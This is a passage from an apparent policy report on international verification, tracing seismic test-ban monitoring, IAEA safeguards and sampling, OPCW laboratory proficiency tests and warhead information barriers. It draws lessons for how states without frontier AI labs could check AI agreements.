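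The seismic evidence also raised doubts about monitoring. In December 1961 the United States set off a bomb called Gnome 350 metres down in New Mexico salt. Seismic readings put it about 130 kilometres deep, which would have marked it as an earthquake. They also placed it outside the area that inspectors could have searched under Soviet rules.

In July 1963 the governments settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could check from outside the other's territory. The treaty set up no joint monitoring. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had asked for in 1963, even without the network proposed in 1958.

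### The Group of Scientific Experts

Two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, attended another meeting of experts in Geneva in 1973 and decided that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. They began to press for a permanent group with a political mandate. Console, who was Italy's member of the resulting group, recounts this in *The GSE Story* (2025).

Sweden formally proposed the expert group on 22 April 1976 at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the UN-linked body in Geneva where governments negotiated on arms. Under the terms in the conference's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1976), the group was to specify a global network of stations, the data they should send, the communication links, and the work of the data centres. It was also to estimate what size of event the system could detect and identify.

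The same terms barred the group from judging whether the system was good enough to verify a ban. The group would supply facts and leave that judgment to governments, so a state could take part without accepting that the system was adequate.

Sceptics could join because the group was not free to judge whether monitoring was adequate. At the same meeting, the British delegate, Mark Allen, said that national seismic monitoring could not verify a ban, and that in some conditions a blast as large as 50 kilotons might go undetected. He still welcomed the Swedish plan. If the group had been free to make that judgment, Britain would have had a reason to keep its scientists away or to tell them what to conclude.

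The group first met in August 1976. Twenty-seven states took part in one or more of its first four sessions, and only four of them had set off a nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union missed the first session but came to later ones. China had joined by 1986. The group had two chairmen in twenty years, both Swedish, and its first scientific secretary came from Norway.

States without nuclear weapons could contribute more than in 1958. A seismic network needs stations in many countries, and a quiet site in Norway or Australia is useful whether or not the country has nuclear weapons. Earthquakes happen every day and reveal no military secrets, so a Peruvian seismologist could practise on the same events as an American one.

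The group kept the cost of joining low. Each station's analysts would measure a signal's arrival time, strength and frequency, and send these few numbers over the links that weather services used. They would send the full recording only if another country asked for it. The Committee on Disarmament recorded that in 1982 Norway demonstrated a data exchange system that ran on a cheap microprocessor.

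The group spent part of its time on working papers and also tested its design. *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (Dahlman, 2013) describes three large trials.

| Trial | Who took part | Data centres | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Routine exchange of measurements |
| 1991 | About as many | The same three and Canberra | Digital recordings and direct links between computers |
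| 1995–2000 | 60 countries, 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | One, near Washington | Continuous data from the primary stations |

The results of the 1991 trial led the group to replace its several data centres with one. In the last trial, visiting scientists from many countries helped to run the prototype centre, which listed 99,212 events over five years. Several of the people it trained later worked on the permanent system. By then, delegates who doubted an estimate could check it against records their own countries had helped to collect.

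Experts also reported to their own governments. In the confidential *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (1977), Basham, a Canadian government seismologist, told officials in Ottawa what the group had agreed. Canada therefore had a government employee who had taken part in the group and could explain the system.

VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), from a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties, credits the group with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when few governments wanted one. But the group did not bring about the treaty. Negotiations started in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and most nuclear powers had stopped testing. The group's work let the negotiators start with a tested design. Dahlman, who chaired the group for more than half its life, describes this work as groundwork and no substitute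 for political talks. For political reasons, the group had to limit itself to seismology, though negotiators later used its network as a template for other methods.

### The monitoring system and who judges the data

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, after India had blocked agreement in Geneva. It is not yet in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Meanwhile, a preparatory organisation in Vienna runs the monitoring system.

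| Type of station | Planned number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Tremors, with data sent continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Tremors, with data sent on request |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, gases |

Sixteen laboratories also analyse radioactive samples. About nine in ten of these facilities are running. The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where computers produce a first list of events within about two hours. Analysts check the list and issue a corrected bulletin some days later.

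Each member can set up a national data centre, often a few people in a geological survey or a university, which receives the raw data and the bulletins. Members pay according to the UN scale, so a poor country pays very little for the same data that the United States gets. The organisation trains staff from poorer countries, gives their centres computers and software, and pays for some of their experts to attend technical meetings in Vienna. Many governments also use the data to study earthquakes or warn of tsunamis, which gives them a reason to keep the centres open in years without nuclear tests.

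The data centre can filter out events that look natural, but the treaty leaves states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. The nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, draw conclusions themselves. Leaving judgement to states follows from Sweden's terms of 1976, and it best suits governments with their own seismologists. The treaty gives the others some help by letting any member ask the centre to analyse a particular event free of charge. The result counts as that member's own finding, although every other member can see it.

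### North Korea and the alleged Chinese test

North Korea tested six nuclear weapons between 2006 and 2017. The first had a yield below one kiloton, and the monitoring network was only partly built, but more than twenty stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected a radioactive gas consistent with a release from the test site. More than a hundred stations recorded the much larger 2017 test. After each test, every member state with a working data centre could examine the evidence without relying on American or Chinese intelligence.

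These were easy cases, because North Korea announced its tests. A harder one came in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. He also said China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China denied the accusation.

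Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation in Vienna, said the network had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. He later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, and that nobody could identify their cause with confidence from those data alone. Another American official put the magnitude at 2.75 and said it was almost certainly an explosion.

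The records could not settle the matter, because either a muffled nuclear test or something harmless could have produced the magnitude 2.75 reading. By the formula for the main Soviet test site, which is also in Central Asia, an ordinary underground blast of that magnitude equals about five tons of TNT, and a quarry can produce a blast of that size. A 300-ton bomb would normally register about 4.06, so a cavity would have had to weaken its signal about twentyfold. The Americans had measured a seventyfold reduction in 1966. This calculation is rough, but small errors in the formula would not change the conclusion.

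Seismologists in any member state could examine the Kazakh recording, and several independent groups did. This was an improvement on 1959, when the Americans owned nearly all the data. But outsiders could not check any secret intelligence Washington had. Inspectors could not visit the site either, because the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, a paper by Rombach and Wirth from the German institute SWP, treats the accusation as unconfirmed.

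*U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel on 30 September 2026 to imitate a decoupled nuclear test. If Washington publishes the recordings, other countries can use them to re-examine the events of 2020. Otherwise, American analysts will understand decoupling better and everyone else will have to rely on their conclusions.

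Independent experts can also face personal risk. China has held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who studied underground nuclear tests, since November 2024 on spying charges, according to supporters and a US senator quoted in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026). A government that wants to recruit scientists for this kind of work has to be able to protect them.

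### A shared model in the Law of the Sea talks

Delegates can also share a model instead of data. In the 1970s, states negotiating a new Law of the Sea had to decide what companies should pay to mine metals from the deep ocean floor. India, speaking for developing countries, proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site. The United States wanted no initial fee. No company had mined the seabed commercially, so nobody knew what a mine would earn.

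A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a computer model of the costs and income of a deep-seabed mine. James Sebenius, who served on the American delegation, describes in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984) how delegates came to use it. Roger Fisher and William Ury recount in *Getting to Yes* (1981) that the Indian delegate asked what effect the proposed fee would have. The model showed that a company would have to pay the fee about five years before earning anything, which would make most mines impossible to finance. The delegate agreed to reconsider. The Americans, who had got most of their information from mining companies, learned from the model that a mine could afford some fee.

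The model came from the United States, and an American government agency had helped to pay for it, so developing countries had reason to be suspicious. Several things helped to overcome their suspicion. The team had not built the model to support any delegation's proposal. It published its assumptions and was open about how uncertain they were. Delegates could question the builders at informal seminars, which Quaker and Methodist groups helped to organise outside the formal sessions. Delegates with no training in finance could suggest a fee and see how it changed the profit. The model also produced some results that were unwelcome to each side, which was evidence that its builders were not working for either.

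The United States refused to sign the convention in 1982, mainly over parts of the mining rules other than the agreed payment terms. States dropped the detailed payment terms in 1994.

### The nearest equivalents in AI

Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists, who sign joint statements but speak only for themselves. Unofficial meetings like these can give governments ideas. In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at an unofficial conference suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, and within months the Soviet government proposed them in the official talks. The talks still failed because the two governments could not agree on numbers.

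Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined what such scientists could safely study together. For each of four areas of research, they asked whether joint work might speed up dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage.

They judged verification and shared protocols less difficult than the other areas. Verification is less difficult because a method for confirming how much compute a training run used does not make anyone's models better. The main danger is that a partner might plant a hidden weakness in the method and later use it to fake compliance, so they suggested developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are less difficult because they mostly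 record what all sides already know, though states may still try to tilt the standards in their own favour.

Shared infrastructure looked harder, because a partner could use the same computers to build something harmful. Evaluations also looked harder, because some draw on secret knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons. This is a problem for states without a frontier lab, which need to understand evaluations more than anything else on the list. Bucknall and colleagues studied the risks between rivals such as the United States and China, and did not consider which work would most help other states.

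The unofficial dialogues lack three things that the Group of Scientific Experts had: a mandate from governments, a shared store of data, and a trial repeated every few years to see whether its methods had improved. Without a mandate, no ministry has to send a specialist, pay for equipment or read the results. The official dialogue between the United States and China has a mandate, but other states have no seat in it.

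Data may be the hardest of these to supply, because AI has no natural equivalent of earthquakes and companies guard their frontier models. The closest substitute is probably open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each national team in a group could test the same model separately, and the group could then compare the results and find out why they differ. This would reveal little about the most capable unreleased models, but seismologists learned a great deal from earthquakes, which also differ from the nuclear explosions they were trying to detect.

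Daley calls the seismologists' group an imperfect model because it took two decades and worked inside existing arms-control institutions. He recommends short cycles of testing that governments can revise, perhaps beginning with separate national or unofficial exercises. A government could ask for an official version at the same time. Sweden had no nuclear weapons when it proposed its terms to the conference in 1976, and a state without a frontier lab could likewise propose terms at the next session of the UN's Global Dialogue.

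## International inspection on behalf of all members: the IAEA

The test-ban organisation leaves its members to judge the data it sends them, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assesses the evidence itself. Its inspectors visit nuclear plants, its analysts compare the findings with what governments have declared, and once a year the agency reports its conclusions about each state to its members. A government with no nuclear engineers receives the same conclusions as the United States, but it does not receive most of the measurements behind them, because the agency promises inspected states to keep their information confidential.

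### What each side gets

In the 1950s, countries that exported reactors and uranium monitored their customers themselves, some by sending inspectors abroad. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how the IAEA gradually took over this work. Governments founded the agency in 1957 to promote and control nuclear energy. It adopted its first inspection procedures in 1959, for a research reactor in Japan that ran on Canadian uranium. Customers had reason to prefer IAEA inspectors, who did not work for the country that sold them the reactor.

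The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made this a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return, they became entitled to help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Those five don't have to accept inspections, though they have voluntarily opened some civilian plants to them. The states that know most about nuclear weapons are therefore among the least inspected. An AI agreement could not exempt the leading states in this way, because most of what inspectors would want to see is in the United States and China.

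The agency's civilian help includes training staff to run radiotherapy machines, helping farmers control insect pests with sterilised insects, and teaching hydrologists to trace groundwater. It also trains young graduates from developing countries in safeguards, its checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A newer scheme called COMPASS helps governments strengthen the offices that keep track of this material. Tariq Rauf, who once headed the IAEA office that coordinated verification policy, told Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that technical cooperation works well and that a single failed project has few consequences. A health ministry that gets training every year also has a reason to stay in the system when inspections are a nuisance.

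### From declaration to conclusion

A government first declares its nuclear material and describes each plant. Plant operators then keep accounts of the material. They take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with the stock they measure at the end. Inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for". At a power station, where the fuel comes in large assemblies that can be counted, the difference should be zero. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, it almost never is, because every scale has some error and some material sticks to the pipes.

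A thief could take a small amount of nuclear material without falsifying the records and hope that measurement error hides the loss. Suppose a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1%, or 80 kg. Inspectors who react only to differences of more than three standard deviations could miss a loss of 200 kg, enough for 25 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each. Reacting to smaller differences would mean accusing more honest operators. According to its safeguards glossary, the IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm to about 1%. Even so, a thousand tests of honest plants would produce about ten false alarms. The agency therefore wants more frequent accounts from the largest plants and installs its own instruments there.

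A thief could also falsify the records so that the books balance. Only an inspector who measured the right container would then find the theft. Measuring takes time, so once inspectors have checked a container, they seal it and often point a camera at it. On the next visit they can check the seal instead of measuring again. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field visits, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

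All this concerns material that a state has declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had built a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, the agency had assumed that any secret programme would have links to the declared plants. In 1997 the agency's Board of Governors, now made up of 35 states, approved an "additional protocol", a voluntary agreement under which a state supplies more information and opens more places to inspectors.

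The conclusions the agency can draw about a state depend on which agreements the state has signed. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 137 had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. The IAEA (2025) concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of these 137 states had remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had anything hidden.

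The agency draws no conclusion about some of the smallest states. Countries with little or no nuclear material may sign a protocol that suspends most inspection rules. The Board tightened the standard text in 2005, and the IAEA has reported that it can no longer reach conclusions on states that still use the old one. Adopting the new text takes only an exchange of letters, but many of these countries probably haven't done so because nobody in the ministry knows why it matters.

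### A calculation that anyone can repeat

Inspectors cannot measure every container, so they must choose how many to check. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, and the inspectors want a 90% chance of noticing if 8 kg is missing. A thief who empties whole cans has to empty four to take that much.

If the inspectors pick *n* cans at random, the chance that they miss any particular empty can is 1 − *n*/200. The chance that they miss all four is roughly this number raised to the fourth power. Setting the result equal to the risk they will accept, 10%, and solving for *n* gives the rule:

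n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of cans in the store (200), d is the number a thief would have to empty (4), and β is the accepted chance of missing the theft (0.1). The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562. Subtracting it from 1 leaves 0.438, and 200 times that is 87.5, so the inspectors must check 88 cans for a 90% chance of detection. For a 50% chance, 32 cans would be enough, and for 20%, 11 cans. The IAEA uses these three levels and calls them high, medium and low. It gives the same formula in its glossary, with D in place of d.

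The formula is an approximation. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact sample size is never larger than the formula's and is at most three items smaller. In this example, the exact size is 87.

A thief can also take a little from many cans.

| How the thief takes 8 kg | d | Cans to check | What the instrument must notice |
|---|---|---|---|
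| Everything from 4 cans | 4 | 88 | An empty can |
| Half of the plutonium from 8 cans | 8 | 51 | A half-empty can |
| A tenth of the plutonium from 40 cans | 40 | 12 | A can that is 10% short |

If a theft is spread across many cans, inspectors can check fewer of them but need more precise instruments. They therefore check many cans with a quick test and a few with a precise one.

Splitting the theft between several kinds of container does not help the thief either. In a technical manual, the IAEA (1982) considered a fuel plant with seven kinds of container and 1,500 kg of uranium missing. It calculated a sample size for each kind that would leave a 5% risk of failing to detect the theft if the whole theft had happened there. It then divided the theft among the containers in three different ways, and the overall risk stayed between 4.3% and 4.9%.

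A delegate with a pocket calculator can repeat this arithmetic and would find out if the agency had checked 40 cans instead of 88. The same arithmetic would work for counting AI chips in a data centre. But checking three of the inputs takes expertise or access. The delegate has to trust that the instruments can detect an empty can and that the operator's list of 200 cans is complete. Iraq's declarations to the agency were incomplete. The delegate also needs to know whether 8 kg is the right amount to look for. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and some physicists think a skilled designer could use much less. To detect the loss of 4 kg, the inspectors would have to check 137 cans.

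### Where a swipe sample goes

The agency looks for undeclared nuclear material by wiping surfaces with cotton and testing the dust it collects. After bombing destroyed a nuclear site in Iraq, inspectors could not take ordinary samples there, so they wiped the wreckage with cotton towels. The towels picked up uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched, according to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*. Such dust survives cleaning, and modern instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram.

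Staff prepare each sampling kit in a clean room and seal it. At the site, at least two people work together. One wipes the surfaces, while the other handles the rest of the equipment and does not touch the cotton. Before they go in, they can wipe their own hands and clothes so that the agency can tell later whether they brought any uranium with them.

The sealed bags go to an IAEA laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Staff there remove the country and site names from the label, screen the sample for radioactivity, and send it to laboratories run by member states. They also send control samples, whose contents only the agency knows, without identifying them as controls. The laboratories measure the proportions of different types of uranium atom in single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which shows whether the uranium has been enriched and how far.

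Because the samples are not labelled with their origin, an American or Russian laboratory that wanted to incriminate a particular country would not know which result to falsify. A laboratory that falsified results at random would risk getting a control sample wrong. However, a laboratory that knows a plant's uranium well might recognise it, and everyone has to trust the agency, which knows where each sample came from.

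Swipe samples can also support an accused state's account. In 2003 they showed highly enriched uranium at Iranian sites where Iran had declared none. Iran said the particles had come in on second-hand equipment from abroad. The agency obtained parts from Pakistan for comparison and reported in 2005 that the evidence, on balance, supported Iran's account of most of the particles.

Few states can do this analysis. Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024), in *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL)*, counted 25 qualified laboratories in twelve member states, plus the European Commission. The agency has about 180 members, so roughly one in fifteen hosts one. The agency's own laboratory can handle at most 20% of the environmental samples. The number of these samples had doubled over a decade to about 600 a year, while the network had hardly grown, and the average sample took a month longer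 to process than in 2019. A new laboratory usually needs two to five years to qualify, so a country would have to start long before a dispute in which it needed the skill.

### How the chemical weapons inspectorate tests its laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which enforces the 193-member Chemical Weapons Convention, also relies on national laboratories. It uses only those it has designated.

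To be designated, a laboratory has to pass proficiency tests, which the OPCW runs about twice a year. The laboratory receives samples, for example of soil or water, to which the organisers have secretly added weapons-related chemicals. It then has 15 days to identify them and document how it did so. A laboratory fails the test if it reports a relevant chemical that is not there. To qualify for designation, it needs at least two As and a B in its three most recent tests, as well as accredited quality control. Once designated, it has to keep taking the tests, and the OPCW suspends it if its results slip.

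The convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any samples that inspectors send away. The inspected state can keep part of each sample or take a duplicate for its own analysis. Using a second laboratory gives no protection if somebody contaminated the sample before it was divided.

The 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, put the system under political pressure. Designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then announced that the Swiss laboratory in Spiez had found traces of a different substance, BZ, which Western armies had once stocked. The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, told member states that the traces came from a control sample to which his staff had added a chemical used to make BZ.

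Lavrov's claim would have sounded plausible to a government that had never heard of control samples, but a chemist who had taken part in a proficiency test would have seen the likely explanation. Governments without such a chemist could still find out that the laboratory had passed its tests, because the OPCW publishes the pass mark and the names of the laboratories that meet it. In this respect, the OPCW's rules help these governments more than the IAEA's annual conclusions, which rest on analysis that outsiders cannot assess.

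### Borrowed money and borrowed experts

The IAEA's safeguards department has around 870 staff from nearly 100 countries, including about 275 inspectors who travel regularly. According to the Belfer Center, the department's annual budget is a little over 3% of the New York police department's.

Richer members make up part of the difference. They develop instruments for the inspectors, pay for some of their own specialists to work in Vienna, and have funded new laboratories at Seibersdorf. Rauf told Gevorgyan that the United States pays about 25% of the agency's regular budget and gives large additional sums. He added that American nuclear weapons laboratories had funded work on the "state-level approach", under which the agency plans inspections for each country from everything it knows about that country. It previously treated all plants of the same type alike. Russia and some other members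 fear that the new approach leaves more room for subjective judgement.

None of this shows that experts on loan distort results, and the blind controls would make that hard with swipe samples. Donors have more influence over which methods the agency develops and which suspicions it has time to follow up. Donors also affect the agency's reputation. Rauf recalled that many members thought the director general who succeeded Mohamed ElBaradei in 2009 was closer to the United States, and said such perceptions are hard to dispel. He believes the current head, Rafael Grossi, has restored much of the agency's standing.

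Inspected states also influence which experts the agency can send, because it needs a state's consent to each inspector it assigns there. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced inspectors working in the country, including specialists in uranium enrichment. Iran had the right to do so, and the agency could not quickly replace the inspectors.

### Intelligence that the accused cannot see

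Inspectors searching for a secret site often learn where to look from another country's spies. Maslov and Ustinov (2020), in *IAEA Verification Activities*, trace the dispute over using such intelligence to December 1991. Hans Blix, then director general, told the Board that the agency would have been a "paper tiger" in Iraq if it had used only the information Iraq gave it. He proposed that two specialists reporting to him should receive intelligence from members and advise him whether to use it. Western governments agreed, but many developing countries objected that the agency would come to depend on national intelligence services. The Board confirmed in 1992 that the agency could seek additional information, but it did not settle how the agency should handle members' intelligence.

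Rauf described the resulting problem to Gevorgyan. A government tells the agency that a country is buying equipment on the black market, but forbids it to show that country the evidence or reveal the source of the intelligence. The agency cannot verify the intelligence itself, so it can only treat it as a reason to ask questions and look for other evidence. The accused country has to answer the allegation without seeing the evidence behind it.

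The agency has caught bad intelligence. In early 2003 it received documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Its staff compared the names and dates in them with public records and found obvious errors. On 7 March ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The United States and its allies still invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

Holding intelligence back can also do harm. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building, without first telling the agency about it. The Belfer Center paper explains that Israel did not want its security to depend on a slow and uncertain process in Vienna. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the site, and let inspectors in only once.

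Maslov and Ustinov are Russian diplomats, and Russia has often defended Iran in Vienna. They proposed that the agency should use outside information in its conclusions only if it is ready to defend that information in open discussion with its members. Western governments called such ideas micromanagement. The proposal would protect accused states, but it would also give intelligence agencies a reason to withhold anything that might expose a source. The Belfer Center paper suggests a partial answer. If a tip names a place, inspectors can check it, and a falsely accused state gains from letting them in.

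### Iran, 2018 to 2026

On 30 April 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Israeli agents had stolen half a ton of documents about a secret Iranian weapons programme. Israel gave the documents to the IAEA. When Netanyahu accused the agency of doing nothing, its director general, Yukiya Amano, replied that it did not take any information at face value.

In 2020 Iran objected that the agency had not properly explained why it wanted to visit two sites. It said that papers based on fabricated intelligence gave the agency no right to go there. The agency replied that it had put all its information through a rigorous corroboration process. On 19 June the Board called on Iran to grant access, with Russia and China voting against. The Board had not decided a safeguards matter by vote in almost ten years.

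Iran let the inspectors in later that year. Swipe samples from those sites and from an earlier one contained uranium particles that Iran had not accounted for. The intelligence had come from a government hostile to Iran, but the agency now had physical evidence of its own. Iran suggested that saboteurs might have planted the uranium.

On 31 May 2025, Grossi gave the Board a report it had requested, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The report said that Iran had not given technically credible explanations for undeclared material and activities at three places that had been part of a secret programme lasting until the early 2000s. It also said that the agency had no credible indications that such a programme was still running. On 12 June the Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran was not complying with its obligations. Israel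 attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites.

Iranian officials accused Grossi of preparing the ground for the attack. Rauf thinks it is wrong to see the report as the basis for military action, and the timing supports him, since no air force plans a campaign of that size in two weeks. He told Gevorgyan that another attack, in 2026, came around 2 March, shortly after a report he dated to 28 February. But the second round of American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

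Iran's parliament passed a law restricting cooperation soon after the first war. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many sites that had not been bombed (IAEA, 2025). In June 2026 an interim accord between Washington and Tehran seemed to open the rest. Grossi said the agency would need access, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow it (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). By November the agency had still not visited the bombed sites.

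Iran argues that nobody can expect normal inspections of a country under attack. In September it called them "materially impracticable", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, Iranian state television. In November it told the agency that talks could not resume while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. It also complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and it asked the agency to keep what it knew confidential, Associated Press reported. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board on 19 November that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

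The agency replied that it was ready to return at short notice and that Iran could begin with gradual, technical steps. It called the lack of information a matter of "proliferation concern". The United States, Britain, France and Germany said there was no technical obstacle to access (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Both sides have a point. Iran's safeguards agreement has no clause that lets it stop inspections because of a threat. But an inspector's findings on what is stored where would help anyone choosing targets, and the agency cannot promise that a member will not attack. The United States and Britain are both demanding access, but they are not equally able to reassure Iran because, of the two, only the United States bombed the sites.

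### What survived the loss of trust

The agency's measurements have held up best. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the first war began. About 265 kg of that was uranium-235, the type that can sustain an explosion. Dividing by 25 kg, the agency's yardstick for one bomb, gives between ten and eleven bombs, which matches Grossi's statement that the stock could be enough for ten. Iran has not published a different figure, and Iran's critics use the agency's.

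The figure is also out of date. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how much survived the bombing or where it is. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant just before the first strikes, and inspectors had been due to visit it on the day the bombing began.

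The IAEA's conclusions fared worse. Its May 2025 report contained a finding against Iran over its past activities but no evidence of a current weapons programme, and governments quoted whichever part suited them. The Board's members voted largely along alliance lines. The vote therefore gave little help to a state without nuclear experts that wanted to know whom to believe, though that state could still have asked what the swipe samples had shown and which laboratories had tested them.

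Inspectors may be able to recover some of the lost knowledge. Grossi said in June 2026 that they would first check whether the agency's seals were still intact. An unbroken seal would make the old measurement of that container usable again. In Syria, physical evidence survived a much longer dispute. Inspectors found uranium particles there in 2008, and the agency settled its open questions in 2026 with the help of a new government, according to a Persian-language report, Radio Farda's *آژانس بین‌المللی انرژی اتمی*. An AI training run leaves no comparable physical residue, so if its operator wiped the records while inspectors were shut out, they might never be able to reconstruct what they had missed.

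## Checking a secret without seeing it

An IAEA inspector can weigh the plutonium in a civilian plant and analyse its composition, but the same measurements of a nuclear warhead are secret because they would help another country build a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to give such help and other states to seek it. So when a nuclear power announces that it has dismantled a warhead, a state without nuclear weapons has to check the claim without learning how the warhead works.

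Inspectors watching from outside would see one sealed container go into a workshop and several come out, and would have to rely on the host (the state that owns the warheads) to tell them what each one held. Since the 1990s, researchers have been trying to build instruments that check what is in a container without opening it.

### What an information barrier shows

An information barrier measures something secret, compares the result with an agreed value, and displays only a green or a red light. For plutonium, it measures radiation that passes through the container wall. Each isotope, or variant, of plutonium gives off gamma rays at its own energies, so a detector can measure the proportions of the isotopes. Plutonium also emits neutrons in small bursts, and the pattern of their arrival indicates how much plutonium there is.

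In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device to check plutonium in containers without revealing weapon secrets. According to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), they considered every possible method of measurement and concluded that each could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore reduced the inspection to three yes-or-no questions, listed in Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* (2021): whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum. To count as weapons-grade, it had to contain at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. Both countries' weapons met that standard, so a "yes" revealed no secrets.

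Suppose the agreed minimum is 2 kg and the container holds 4 kg. The light turns green, and the inspectors learn only that there is more than 2 kg inside. But the host could take out 1.9 kg and still get a green light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) points out that once the parties fix the thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed.

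### Two doubts about one box

The host fears that the box leaks, for example through a hidden transmitter. The inspectors fear that the host has rigged it, for example with a hidden switch that turns the light green. Specialists call the host's check "certification" and the inspectors' check "authentication", and each makes the other harder. If the inspectors bring the box, the host will want to take it apart. Mayhew notes that a host might test the IAEA's equipment by undisclosed methods, reject it without giving a reason, and never return it. If the host builds the box, the inspectors have to trust a machine made by the party they are checking. After use, the box may contain secret data, so the inspectors cannot take it home to examine.

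Designers have several partial answers. The two sides can design the box together and publish the plans, so that everyone knows what should be inside. They can also test it with samples that should pass and samples that should fail. These tests expose a light that is stuck on green, but not a switch that the host turns on later.

Choosing equipment at random guards better against the hidden switch. Suppose the host delivers ten identical boxes, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one box, there is only a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it. If all ten are rigged, the inspectors are sure to open a rigged one. This works only if they can recognise the rigging, and a modern chip has too many tiny parts to check them all.

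In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) describe a prototype device for inspecting warheads, built around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only about 4,200 transistors. The chip's makers never imagined this use, so they had no reason to build in hidden functions that would interfere with an inspection.

Anyone can read the green light on an information barrier, but it takes an engineer to judge whether the result can be trusted. The barrier therefore closes part of the information gap but not the expertise gap, because a state without engineers has to trust whoever examined the device. A monitoring device on AI chips would raise the same problem.

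### The Trilateral Initiative

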